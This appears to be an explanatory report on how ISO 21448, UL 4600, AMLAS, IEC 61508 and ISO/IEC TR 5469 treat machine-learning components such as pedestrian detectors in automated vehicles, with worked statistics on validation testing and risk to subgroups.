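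The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a publicly available specification. ISO wrote it mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance that a person supervises, and warned that more automated cars might need additional measures. Only the stated objectives were binding, so a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved each one. Schnellbach and Griessnig (2019), in *Development of the ISO 21448*, expected a full standard within three years, and ISO published it in June 2022.

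The 2022 edition applies to every level of driving automation and adds duties that apply after release. ISO also changed the definition of a hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour at the vehicle level. Salay and colleagues had recommended a broader definition for ISO 26262 itself. The scope still excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and existing functions with well-trusted tests, such as airbags. The standard therefore doesn't cover the airbag that opened over a pothole, which Spanfelner and colleagues had used as one of their arguments for covering insufficiencies.

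### From triggering condition to harm

ISO defines SOTIF as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies", whether in the intended function or its implementation. A functional insufficiency is either an "insufficiency of specification" or a "performance insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to such behaviour, such as a sensor range that is too short.

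An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definitions of both terms also cover a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

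The trigger is harder to isolate when a detector misses an object. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes in the trigger both the missed object and anything else that made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The detector's wrong output is an "output insufficiency", which may lead to dangerous driving directly or only in combination with a wrong output from another element, such as a radar. The dangerous driving causes harm only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

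### Four areas and a loop

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: improve or restrict the function | Area 1: maintain or enlarge |
| Unknown | Area 3: search for these scenarios | Area 4: no specific work |

At the start of development, Areas 2 and 3 may be too large. The team searches for unknown hazardous scenarios, and each one it finds moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If the team then changes the function so that the car handles the scenario safely, the scenario moves to Area 1. The team aims to argue that both hazardous areas are small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

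The 2019 text illustrates the process with a radar-based emergency brake. The team first specifies the function and its known limitations. It then identifies hazards, including unwanted braking that causes a rear-end collision. It judges severity and controllability much as under ISO 26262, but sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk instead of assigning an ASIL.

Engineers then search for triggers. They can start from a known weakness of a component and ask which situations would expose it, or start from road conditions and ask which components they would disturb. In the example, they list false radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans, and respond by limiting how hard or how long the system may brake. They could also use a better sensor, hand over to the driver, or add a mechanism that recognises when the car is leaving its operational design domain. *Redefining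 Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a definition of safety must include enforcing the limits of that domain.

The team then tests the known scenarios. In the example, the only known trigger left is a moving drink can, which the team considers rare enough to accept. The team also looks for unknown triggers on a long test drive that is representative of the market. If the results at any of these stages are unacceptable, the team returns to modifying the function. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) follows this loop for a trained pedestrian detector. The release decision is acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and since 2022 the process has continued after release with monitoring on the road.

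### What ISO wrote about machine learning

The introduction to the 2019 version mentions machine learning once, among functions that may fail to understand a situation. Annex G gives more detail in two pages of non-binding guidance on "off-line training", meaning training before the product is in use. The annex describes collecting data on test tracks, in simulation and on roads. People label the data, and others may check the labels. After training, the team tests the model against limits on false detections and misses, first on the training data and then on a separately collected and labelled set, because the model may have learned coincidences in the training data. ISO also recommends a failure analysis of the whole training process, including which vehicles, drivers and routes supplied the data.

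The 2022 standard gives its guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft on which members voted, gave it six pages under the title "Implications for machine learning". According to *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by the self-driving truck developer Torc, the standard calls for identifying potential insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in its measurement data. Section D.2.5 describes an analysis of the off-line training process. The annex is informative, so these are recommendations. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) listed three automotive documents on the safety of AI, of which only ISO 21448 had already been published.

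An overview table in the introduction to the 2022 version puts insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within the scope of ISO 21448, but neither version classifies the trained model itself. Which standard applies depends on the kind of error. If a memory fault alters a weight, the hardware rules of ISO 26262 apply. If a programmer's mistake scrambles the camera image before it reaches the network, Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies. If the hardware and code work correctly and the network still fails to detect a person, the error falls under SOTIF.

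*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adopts this division and analyses the weaknesses of neural networks in an "otherwise fault-free system". BSI does the same in a worked example of a traffic-sign detector, leaving random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform to other work.

The same analysis also applies to systems without a trained model. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) uses it on a path planner based on model predictive control, a conventional technique that repeatedly calculates the best next movements. ISO 21448 is therefore closest to the system-property classification. It defines the intended function for the whole vehicle, and a model matters for how it affects the vehicle's behavior.

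### How long a test without incidents must last

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) states that machine learning needs numerical requirements in addition to the methods ISO 26262 prescribes. ISO 21448 gives developers two kinds of number. An acceptance criterion states the tolerable risk, such as one accident per given number of kilometres. A validation target is a value used to argue that the system meets that criterion, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour.

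Suppose hazardous events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of observing none in τ hours is:

P(no events) = e^(−λτ)

The team wants a test so long that a system with a rate of λ or worse would rarely pass it by luck. For a confidence of C, the chance of such luck may be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−λτ) equal to 1 − C gives:

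τ = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and 95% confidence:

τ = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

At an average of 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion kilometres. ISO printed the formula in Annex C of the 2019 text, but wrote alongside it that a clean test shows a rate "greater than or equal to" λ, evidently a mistake for "less than".

The result depends on several assumptions:

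- The test hours must represent real use. Thirty million hours on sunny motorways reveal little about city streets at dusk.
- Events must be independent. Copies of one network make the same mistake at the same badly lit crossing, so a thousand cars on similar routes provide less evidence than their total hours suggest.
- Somebody must notice every hazardous event. A missed pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement may leave no trace.
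- The system must stay the same throughout the test.

Retraining breaks the last assumption because it can introduce new errors, so strictly the count of hours returns to zero. A million customers driving an hour a day would take a month to gather another 30 million hours, so a company that retrains monthly would replace each network just as it finished gathering them. ISO advises retesting known triggers on every release and documenting complete testing of any version meant for production, although the team may reduce the scope of testing if it can justify this. The team can also run the new network on recorded drives. This works fairly well for recognition errors, because the recorded images do not depend on what the new network decides, but recordings the team has used for training are no longer independent evidence.

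Restarting the test after an incident may not be enough. ISO notes that if a problem appears early, the additional testing may need to exceed τ to reach the same confidence. Intuitively, an early incident is evidence that the system is unreliable, and the team cannot be sure that its repair has worked.

### Ways to shorten the test

ISO concedes that the required distance can be impractical, and lets developers replace part of the driving with simulation and experience from similar systems. A team can also count only errors that could cause harm. Annex B of the 2019 text does this for unwanted emergency braking, requiring that the system should not expose drivers to more rear-end collisions than they already accept. For each range of speed limits, the distance to test is:

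D = Cₐ × (N × K ÷ A) × P

N is the number of cars in the country, K the distance each drives in a year, A the yearly number of rear-end collisions, P the probability that an unwanted braking event causes a collision, and Cₐ a safety margin. A hypothetical country with 30 million cars, 12,000 km per car and 300,000 collisions a year has one collision per 1.2 million km. If 5% of unwanted braking events cause a collision, one unwanted braking event per 60,000 km is tolerable. With a margin of 2, the team tests for 120,000 km. By the zero-event formula, a test of that length with no unwanted braking gives about 86% confidence, and a margin of 3 would give 95%.

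Testing components separately reduces the effort further if their errors are independent. To show that a camera and a radar together miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10 million, a team needs about 30 million encounters in which at least one of them detects the person. If the team tests them separately, about 30,000 encounters without a miss would show that the camera misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 would show that the radar misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the combined confidence would be somewhat lower. The errors may not be independent, since heavy rain can affect both sensors at once, so ISO requires developers to account for any dependence.

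### Is a mislabelled image a fault?

If somebody labels a wheelchair user in a training image as a shopping trolley, and the network later misses a wheelchair user on the road, the label can reasonably be called a systematic fault. A person made an identifiable mistake during development, and a change to the process could have prevented it. Annex G of the 2019 text supports this reading. ISO writes there that training can introduce "systematic faults", and suggests justifying training tools under the ISO 26262 rules for software tools that may put errors into a product.

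It is also reasonable to call the result an insufficiency. One wrong label among millions may change nothing, and it is hard to show that it caused this particular miss. The network runs correctly but performs poorly in certain conditions, which fits ISO's description of a performance insufficiency.

The difficulty extends beyond labels, because any failure to detect a pedestrian can also count as a deviation from a requirement to brake. *STEAM & MoSAFE* therefore treats component insufficiencies as a subject of both standards.

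The introduction to ISO 21448:2022 acknowledges that "one could interpret" insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. This is a decent reason for having two documents, but it doesn't settle which team must act on the mislabelled image. Checking labels is a process control of the kind ISO 26262 uses, while testing with wheelchair users at dusk is SOTIF work. The choice matters because an ISO 26262 requirement carries an ASIL with prescribed methods and a SOTIF finding does not. The safer course is to do both and record who is responsible for the data. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended the causal model with classes of root cause.

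ISO could revisit the boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 in the next edition. According to DIN, the same working group on functional safety began revising ISO 21448 on 14 October 2025. By mid-2026, ISO's French project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, still listed the revision as a newly registered project. The scope on that page was the same as in 2022 and still excluded faults that ISO 26262 covers.

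### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Critics can also object that Area 3 can't be measured, because nobody can count unknown scenarios. ASAM, an automotive standards organisation, points out in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that testing all of them is impossible. It also found that the committee draft did not explain how to combine simulation with test tracks and road driving.

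ISO treats the four areas as a "mental model" and does not require a count. Risk depends on how often a car meets a hazardous scenario, and random driving can establish an upper limit on that rate without anyone listing the scenarios. This reply is statistically sound but less helpful for reducing the risk. If there were 10,000 different hazardous scenarios, each occurring once in 10 billion hours, together they would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target in the earlier calculation. A team that found and fixed one would reduce the total by only a ten-thousandth, and the next incident would almost certainly involve another. More general measures, such as a lower speed or an independent sensor, would then achieve more than fixing scenarios one at a time.

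Traffic also changes after validation. A new type of scooter, for example, can create hazardous scenarios that did not exist before, which is a good reason for the monitoring duties ISO added in 2022.

### The pedestrian detector under ISO 21448

The team with the braking network can now classify its failure to detect the wheelchair user. The failure is an insufficiency of specification if the data requirements never mentioned wheelchair users, and a performance insufficiency if they did and the network still performs poorly. The triggering condition is a wheelchair user crossing in poor light. Once the team knows about this scenario, it belongs to Area 2, and the team can add training images, give the radar more influence or lower the car's speed at dusk. If the team retrains the network, it must test the network again.

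The acceptance criterion determines how many misses are tolerable. One principle in the 2019 text is that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones. In a car without automatic braking, only the driver can brake for a pedestrian, so adding a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 looks like a clear improvement, provided that drivers do not pay less attention because they trust it. A driverless car has no driver to catch the miss, so it must be compared with human drivers.

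A low average miss rate can hide a group of people the network never detects. Suppose 1 in 20,000 pedestrian encounters involves a wheelchair user at dusk. A network that missed every one of them could still meet a limit of 1 miss in 10,000. The 2019 text also requires that no scenario be systematically unacceptable, even if the fleet average is low. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the car brake too hard, but the condition applies even more strongly to a group of people the car never detects.

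The team can apply that condition only to scenarios it has found. At ten pedestrian encounters an hour, a test car would meet a wheelchair user at dusk about once in 2,000 hours. If such encounters occur at random, a 2,000-hour test programme has a 37% chance of including none.

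## UL 4600: the trained model inside a safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is an American standard for cars, trucks and other vehicles that operate without human supervision. It fully adopts the system-property classification, which ISO 21448 leans towards. The developer must write a safety case for the whole vehicle and everything its safety relies on, and the trained model is one part of that case.

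### From a talk in 2018 to three editions

Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about self-driving vehicles at an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event on 26 April 2018, a month after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a possible standard with him after the event. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal.

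UL had a draft by March 2019. A panel then approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments. Its 31 voting members came from developers such as Uber and Aurora, from insurers and universities, and from the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group. UL published the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020.

The non-profit that publishes UL 4600 is now named UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). The certification company UL is a separate business, and Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says developers do not have to hire it.

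The second edition followed in March 2022. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for sensors and object tracking, and a new requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand. The committee also gave the independent assessor a larger role.

The third edition, published in March 2023, added trucks. UL had started a separate trucking standard, but according to ULSE's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, panel members decided that automated trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify one. The third edition also covers in more detail what happens after a crash, such as how emergency responders can handle the vehicle safely.

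The third edition was still the most recent in mid-2026, although Koopman had expected a new one every year or two. The committee has kept working on the text. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission planned to attend a committee meeting in April 2025. The commission listed the matters for discussion as the scope of the safety case, additional topics for developers to consider and the difficulties of implementing the standard.

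### How the safety case works

UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

The safety case covers the "item", which can include more than the vehicle. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) explains that the committee chose this word because safety may also depend on infrastructure, services and support processes. For example, a route planner on a remote server is part of the item if it helps to control the car.

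*Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars* (Lee and Ihm, 2021) divides the work into four steps. The developer first states the operational design domain, then claims that the car has the properties it needs to be safe there. The developer next argues that the car will have those properties if certain conditions hold, and finally presents evidence from analysis, simulation, measurement or tests that the conditions do hold.

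ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) describes a webinar in which Koopman gave the example of a car avoiding pedestrians. The car may steer around the pedestrians it has detected, and stop if it cannot. Neither action helps a person the car has not detected. The safety case therefore also needs to claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough, and the evidence for that claim has to come largely from the trained model.

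Most of the standard consists of "prompt elements", which are hazards, conditions and pitfalls that developers might otherwise overlook. They include lightning striking a moving car and pieces of black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt belongs to one of four grades, which Lee and Ihm explain as follows:

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow the text exactly |
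| Required | Follow the text exactly, unless the nature of the item makes this impossible; then explain why and adapt it |
| Highly recommended | Follow it where possible, though omission is sometimes acceptable |
| Recommended | Follow it if useful |

The lists are not exhaustive, and developers must add whatever else matters for their vehicle. They can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but then they must argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) illustrates this with a car that does not operate in snow. Snow may still start during a trip, so the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane and presents evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

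Developers also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims and assumptions in the safety case still hold after release. Suppose the case includes the assumption that the radar catches 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians the camera misses, but road data shows that it catches only 990. The developer must then find the cause and correct it. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list training data among the possible causes, along with faults in testing, operation and procedures.

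### What "technology neutral" means

UL calls the standard technology neutral because it does not require any particular technology. A developer may use cameras without lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or a single end-to-end network that drives the whole car, a design that fits badly with ISO 26262. The end-to-end design may still make the safety case harder to write, because it may have no separate pedestrian detector whose performance could support a claim about detection.

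Developers can also choose which other standards to use. They may apply ISO 26262 to faults and ISO 21448 to insufficiencies and include the results in the safety case as evidence, but UL 4600 does not require either. Koopman (2022), in *The UL 4600 Guidebook*, calls UL 4600 an umbrella that keeps things from being missed. A supplier can also write part of the argument separately and give the carmaker the safety information it needs without revealing the internal design.

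The standard has no pass or fail criteria for safety, does not set an acceptable level of risk and does not cover road testing, according to UL (2020). It also excludes ethical questions, such as how to compare the severity of different accidents.

Human supervision is also outside UL 4600's scope. A developer cannot count on an alert driver to correct the car's mistakes. If the car is supposed to give ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers a failure to give that warning, but not whether ten seconds is enough for a person to take over.

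### What a developer must argue about a trained model

Sections 8.3 to 8.5 contain the requirements for sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined the version the panel voted on, which is mostly identical to the first edition. According to the review, the standard specifies claims the manufacturer must support but does not prescribe how to test perception. For the claim that perception works acceptably well, the evidence must include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the car misses) and false positives (objects it detects that are not there), and the manufacturer may add other measures.

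The safety case must also address the effects of data that may be wrong, incomplete or biased, including training and test data. If someone has labelled a wheelchair user as a shopping trolley, the developer doesn't need to decide whether the error is a systematic fault or a functional insufficiency, because the same safety case covers both. It has to show that the developer would find such labels or that the car remains acceptably safe despite them.

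The developer must argue separately that the model is robust, because a model that performs well on clean test images may fail when rain or dirt on the lens slightly alters the image. The developer must also consider situations that the data represents poorly or not at all. Since nobody can list them all, the argument may rely partly on measures outside the model.

Retraining changes the evidence for all of these claims. The safety case covers the lifecycle, including updates, so the developer has to decide which test results still apply to the new weights and which tests to repeat.

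A company that follows Part 6 of ISO 26262 can show that it correctly applied a method the standard highly recommends. Under UL 4600, it must also explain which claim the result supports and why the result is sufficient. For example, full test coverage of a network's code is weak evidence that the network detects pedestrians, however carefully the team measured the coverage.

Lee and Ihm think the older approach would be impractical for driverless cars because each manufacturer combines AI techniques in its own way. A committee would have to prescribe a vast number of technical checks and revise them constantly. UL 4600 requires developers to combine the strongest methods available to them, so Lee and Ihm do not regard it as more lenient.

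### AMLAS: an argument for the model itself

A safety case for a whole vehicle can cover its models in too little detail. In the *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025), Paul Schmitt of Torc, a self-driving truck developer, included UL 4600 only "to a lesser extent" in his list of standards relevant to machine learning. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024), Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that UL 4600 gives guidance on building a case, but point to the complexity of the vehicles, the novelty of the technology and the number of other rules developers must satisfy. Wagner helped start the standard, and the framework is his company's attempt to add the detail.

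Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that focuses on the model. It divides the work into six stages and 17 activities, and provides argument patterns, which are templates of linked claims that a team completes with its own evidence.

In the first stage, the team starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and identifies what the ML component must contribute. In the second, the team turns that contribution into requirements it can test on a model. "The car must not hit pedestrians" might become a maximum miss rate at a stated distance, which must hold for people in any posture and in poor light.

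In the third stage, the team specifies what the data must contain and justifies the specification, then checks whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the pedestrian detector, a balanced dataset might need far more wheelchair users than a random sample of street scenes would contain.

In the fourth stage, the team trains the model and tests it during development. Verification is a separate fifth stage that uses data the developers have not seen, so they cannot tune the model to pass. In the sixth stage, the team puts the model into the larger system and tests it there. A detector that meets its requirements on recorded images may still fail in the car if its results arrive too late for the car to brake in time.

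AMLAS answers the complaint fairly well. The vehicle's safety case can contain a chain of claims from the road hazard down to the choice of training images, instead of a single miss rate, and an assessor can question each link. But even a perfect argument about the model will not correct a mistake higher in the safety case, such as giving the detector the wrong task or assuming too much of the radar. AMLAS also leaves the developer to choose and justify the limits on error.

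### Checking a real framework against the standard

Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, published its Safety Case Framework in July 2019, nine months before the first edition of UL 4600, and let others reuse it. Uber ATG's head of safety, Nat Beuse, sat on the UL 4600 panel. The framework's main claim was that Uber's vehicles were safe enough to be on public roads.

In 2021, two researchers in Japan ran an experiment on how to check Uber's framework against UL 4600, although Uber had not claimed that it conformed. They calculated conformance ratios between the two, then analysed the structure of the framework's argument to learn what kind of reasoning suits self-driving vehicles.

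A conformance ratio helps find topics a company has left out, but it measures coverage rather than safety. A company could address every clause with a claim and still have poor evidence for the claims that matter most. The checker also has to decide whether two differently worded claims mean the same thing, which is harder than checking whether a team used a listed method.

### Who judges the argument?

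One objection is that the developer writes the safety case and the independent assessor may work for the same company. Koopman replies that the assessor must be independent of the development team but need not be external, although he encourages companies to use an outside firm. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the case was complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judged its technical content. Since 2022 the assessor has also had to examine the technical content, which partly answers the objection.

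Outsiders still learn very little, because the company does not have to publish its safety case and receives no special certificate for conforming. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." Confidentiality may make companies more candid in their internal documents, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether an assessment was rigorous or lenient.

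A well-written safety case can also persuade reviewers without being sound. For instance, it might assume that regular washing will keep the cameras clean, and reviewers may accept this because it sounds reasonable. UL 4600 lists common pitfalls and provides prompts that the assessor can use as a checklist, which helps to expose missing topics. The pitfalls and prompts help less when a topic is covered but the evidence is weak, because the assessor then needs to know enough about machine learning to recognise the weakness.

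A more basic problem is that UL 4600 sets no thresholds. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the case decides what safe means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Koopman co-wrote, acknowledges this latitude. Two companies could both conform while accepting quite different accident rates. Koopman answers that the standard is for judging the explanation, and that "acceptably safe" means a low rate of loss and cannot mean zero. UL leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept. This is defensible for a committee of engineers, but a regulator cannot tell from conformance alone whether a car is safe enough.

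Koopman also disagrees that the standard came too early and would lock in old technology. He points out that it does not require a particular design and that the committee can revise it at any time. He tells companies that complain about its length that they "only have to do the stuff that matters". This somewhat understates the work, because the developer must often argue why a topic does not matter, as with the car that avoids snow.

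In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) questioned the definition of a safety case, which refers to "a given operating environment", because roads change and nobody can describe them completely. He proposed treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, rather than as a total risk to minimise.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Companies mostly use UL 4600 as guidance, according to its publisher, ULSE. ULSE cites Waymo, which refers to the standard in the document describing its safety case approach, and Aurora, which refers to it in its "Safety Case 101". Such a reference shows that a company has considered the standard, but it is weaker than a claim to conform to all of it.

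Engineers also use UL 4600 to organise other standards. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses UL 4600 for the overarching safety case and an ISO standard to evaluate driving scenarios. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, a newer document on designing and testing automated driving.

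UL 4600 is voluntary, and no law appears to require it. US officials have taken part in the committee's work, but their participation does not make the standard binding. ULSE reported in June 2023 that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

The standard could still matter in court. Lee and Ihm explain that South Korea, like most countries, lets a manufacturer escape liability if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Many lawyers there think strict compliance with safety standards can provide this proof. A thorough safety case might therefore protect a company, but one that records a known gap and a poor reason for accepting it could weaken the company's defense.

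### The pedestrian detector in a driverless car

UL 4600 applies fully only if the braking network is used in a car with no driver to catch its mistakes. The developer of such a car claims that it avoids pedestrians, and supports this with claims about detection, steering and stopping. The evidence on detection must include the network's miss rate and false detection rate, and the developer could use AMLAS for the argument about the data behind these rates.

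The standard highly recommends adding up the risks to obtain a total for the whole item. Suppose again that the car has ten pedestrian encounters an hour, that 1 in 20,000 involves a wheelchair user at dusk, and that the network misses all of these. It also misses 1 in 20,000 of the other pedestrians. If the radar fails to prevent a collision after 1 in 1,000 misses, then:

Wheelchair users at dusk: 10 × 1/20,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour

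Everyone else: 10 × 1/20,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour

The total is one collision per million hours. A developer who had set that rate as acceptable could argue that the car is safe, even though a wheelchair user at dusk would face 20,000 times the risk per encounter of any other pedestrian. To rule this out, the safety case needs a separate claim about the risk to each group, supported by that group's miss rate.

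Monitoring could reveal the problem after release. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet about five wheelchair users at dusk every day. If the developer counts the people whom the radar detects and the network misses, a pattern should appear within weeks, well before the first collision, which would be expected after about 200 days. But this works only if somebody chose that indicator in advance and examines who the missed people were.

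## IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469: AI sorted into technology classes

UL 4600 allows developers to use machine learning if they can argue that the vehicle is safe. Many engineers believe that IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, forbids machine learning because of one row in a table of software techniques. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of AI in safety-related systems more broadly and sorts AI technology into three classes.

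### Does IEC 61508 ban AI?

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. In the 2010 edition, the table on software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a technique. At SIL 1, the lowest level, it is "neither recommended nor not recommended" (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, *AI at work*, 2021). At SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, it is rated "NR" (not recommended).

Many readers apply the row to AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the row as advice against using AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as "previously forbidden" in an industry that works under IEC 61508.

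The row covers only AI that helps to predict and correct faults, according to the explanation in Part 7 of the standard, which Braband and Schäbe (2020) quote in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. Under that explanation, "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. This fits a rule-based program that repairs a control system, but a neural network has no such rules. The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same ratings. Both techniques let a control system change itself after a fault, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

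Braband, of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row doesn't apply to a network that performs the control function itself, because such a network is not reacting to a fault. They are right on the wording of the standard. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a team may still use the technique if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees.

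The rest of Part 3 is the real obstacle. A team that trains a network must still trace software requirements, follow coding rules and verify the result, and unreadable weights and missing specifications make this difficult, as they do under ISO 26262. The claim that the standard bans AI is therefore a misreading of the table, but it is fairly accurate in practice.

Some standards may actually prohibit AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 refers to such standards but doesn't name any. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, a blog post by the consultancy Kenexis, quotes a condition that excludes both AI and dynamic reconfiguration. Kenexis attributes the exclusion to the lack of a systematic method for producing such systems and to people's inability to understand their decisions.

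### Counting a model's errors as random failures

Braband and Schäbe proposed a way to assess a trained model under IEC 61508 without waiting for a new edition. Hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required SIL is the same whatever is inside. In the assessment, they would treat a trained model, unlike ordinary software, as a statistical model with a probability of failure and give it part of the budget for dangerous random failures.

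IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures of a continuously operating SIL 2 function to fewer than 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷, that leaves 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the network. A pedestrian detector that misses 0.001 people per hour would fail at about 1,700 times that rate if every miss were dangerous.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Fitting a straight line to each gives the same statistics to at least two decimal places, so an engineer who looked only at the statistics would accept all four fits. But in one set the points follow a curve, in another a single outlier tilts the line, and in a third, one isolated point determines the slope.

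They therefore want the assessor to examine the model's mathematics. Relying on experience is hardly an alternative, since SIL 4 would take as many failure-free hours as the ASIL D hardware target. But their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" from a single measured number, and although an assessor can check such a model on paper, nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights. Becker and colleagues called a similar idea, probabilistic criteria for acceptable risk, "as promising as it is controversial" when it was under consideration for TR 5469.

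### Three classes and six usage levels

ISO and the IEC published an earlier report on trustworthy AI, TR 24028, in 2020. Becker and colleagues write that, for safety-critical functions, it only referred developers to conventional protective devices such as light barriers. TR 5469 also covers AI inside the safety function and AI tools that help to develop one. According to Egawa and Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022), the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI drafted TR 5469 in liaison with a task force from the team that maintains Part 3 of IEC 61508. Egawa and Mariani expected publication in summer 2023, but the catalogue entry for the report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives the date as 8 January 2024.

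The committee defined three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

A linear function whose weights an engineer chose by hand belongs to Class I, because the weights reflect knowledge that a colleague can review. A learned model can also belong to Class I if engineers can extract and check what it has learned. Deep networks usually fall into Class II or III.

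The usage level records what the AI does in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Automated decisions by the function |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system | Possible |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics | Not possible |
| B1 | Used only during development | Possible |
| B2 | Used only during development | Not possible |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | – |
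| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, with no effect on it | – |

The developer then combines the class with the level.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing concepts of risk reduction | Existing concepts plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing concepts | Existing concepts | Existing concepts |

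For Class II, the "appropriate set" differs between usage levels, but the committee did not list it for each level. It gave a survey of methods and two worked examples instead. The table also has no entry for SIL, so a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function end up in the same cell. The hazard analysis still determines the SIL, which does not depend on whether the developer uses AI. An annex suggests stricter data checks for higher requirements but does not tie them to particular SILs.

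### Why the model has to stop learning

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only offline, during development, because a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. At level D it may keep learning in use, because separation prevents it from affecting safety. The text isn't entirely consistent about levels A to C. The table allows only static (offline) learning, whereas a passage on automation just says that developers should consider learning systems "very carefully" before using them at those levels.

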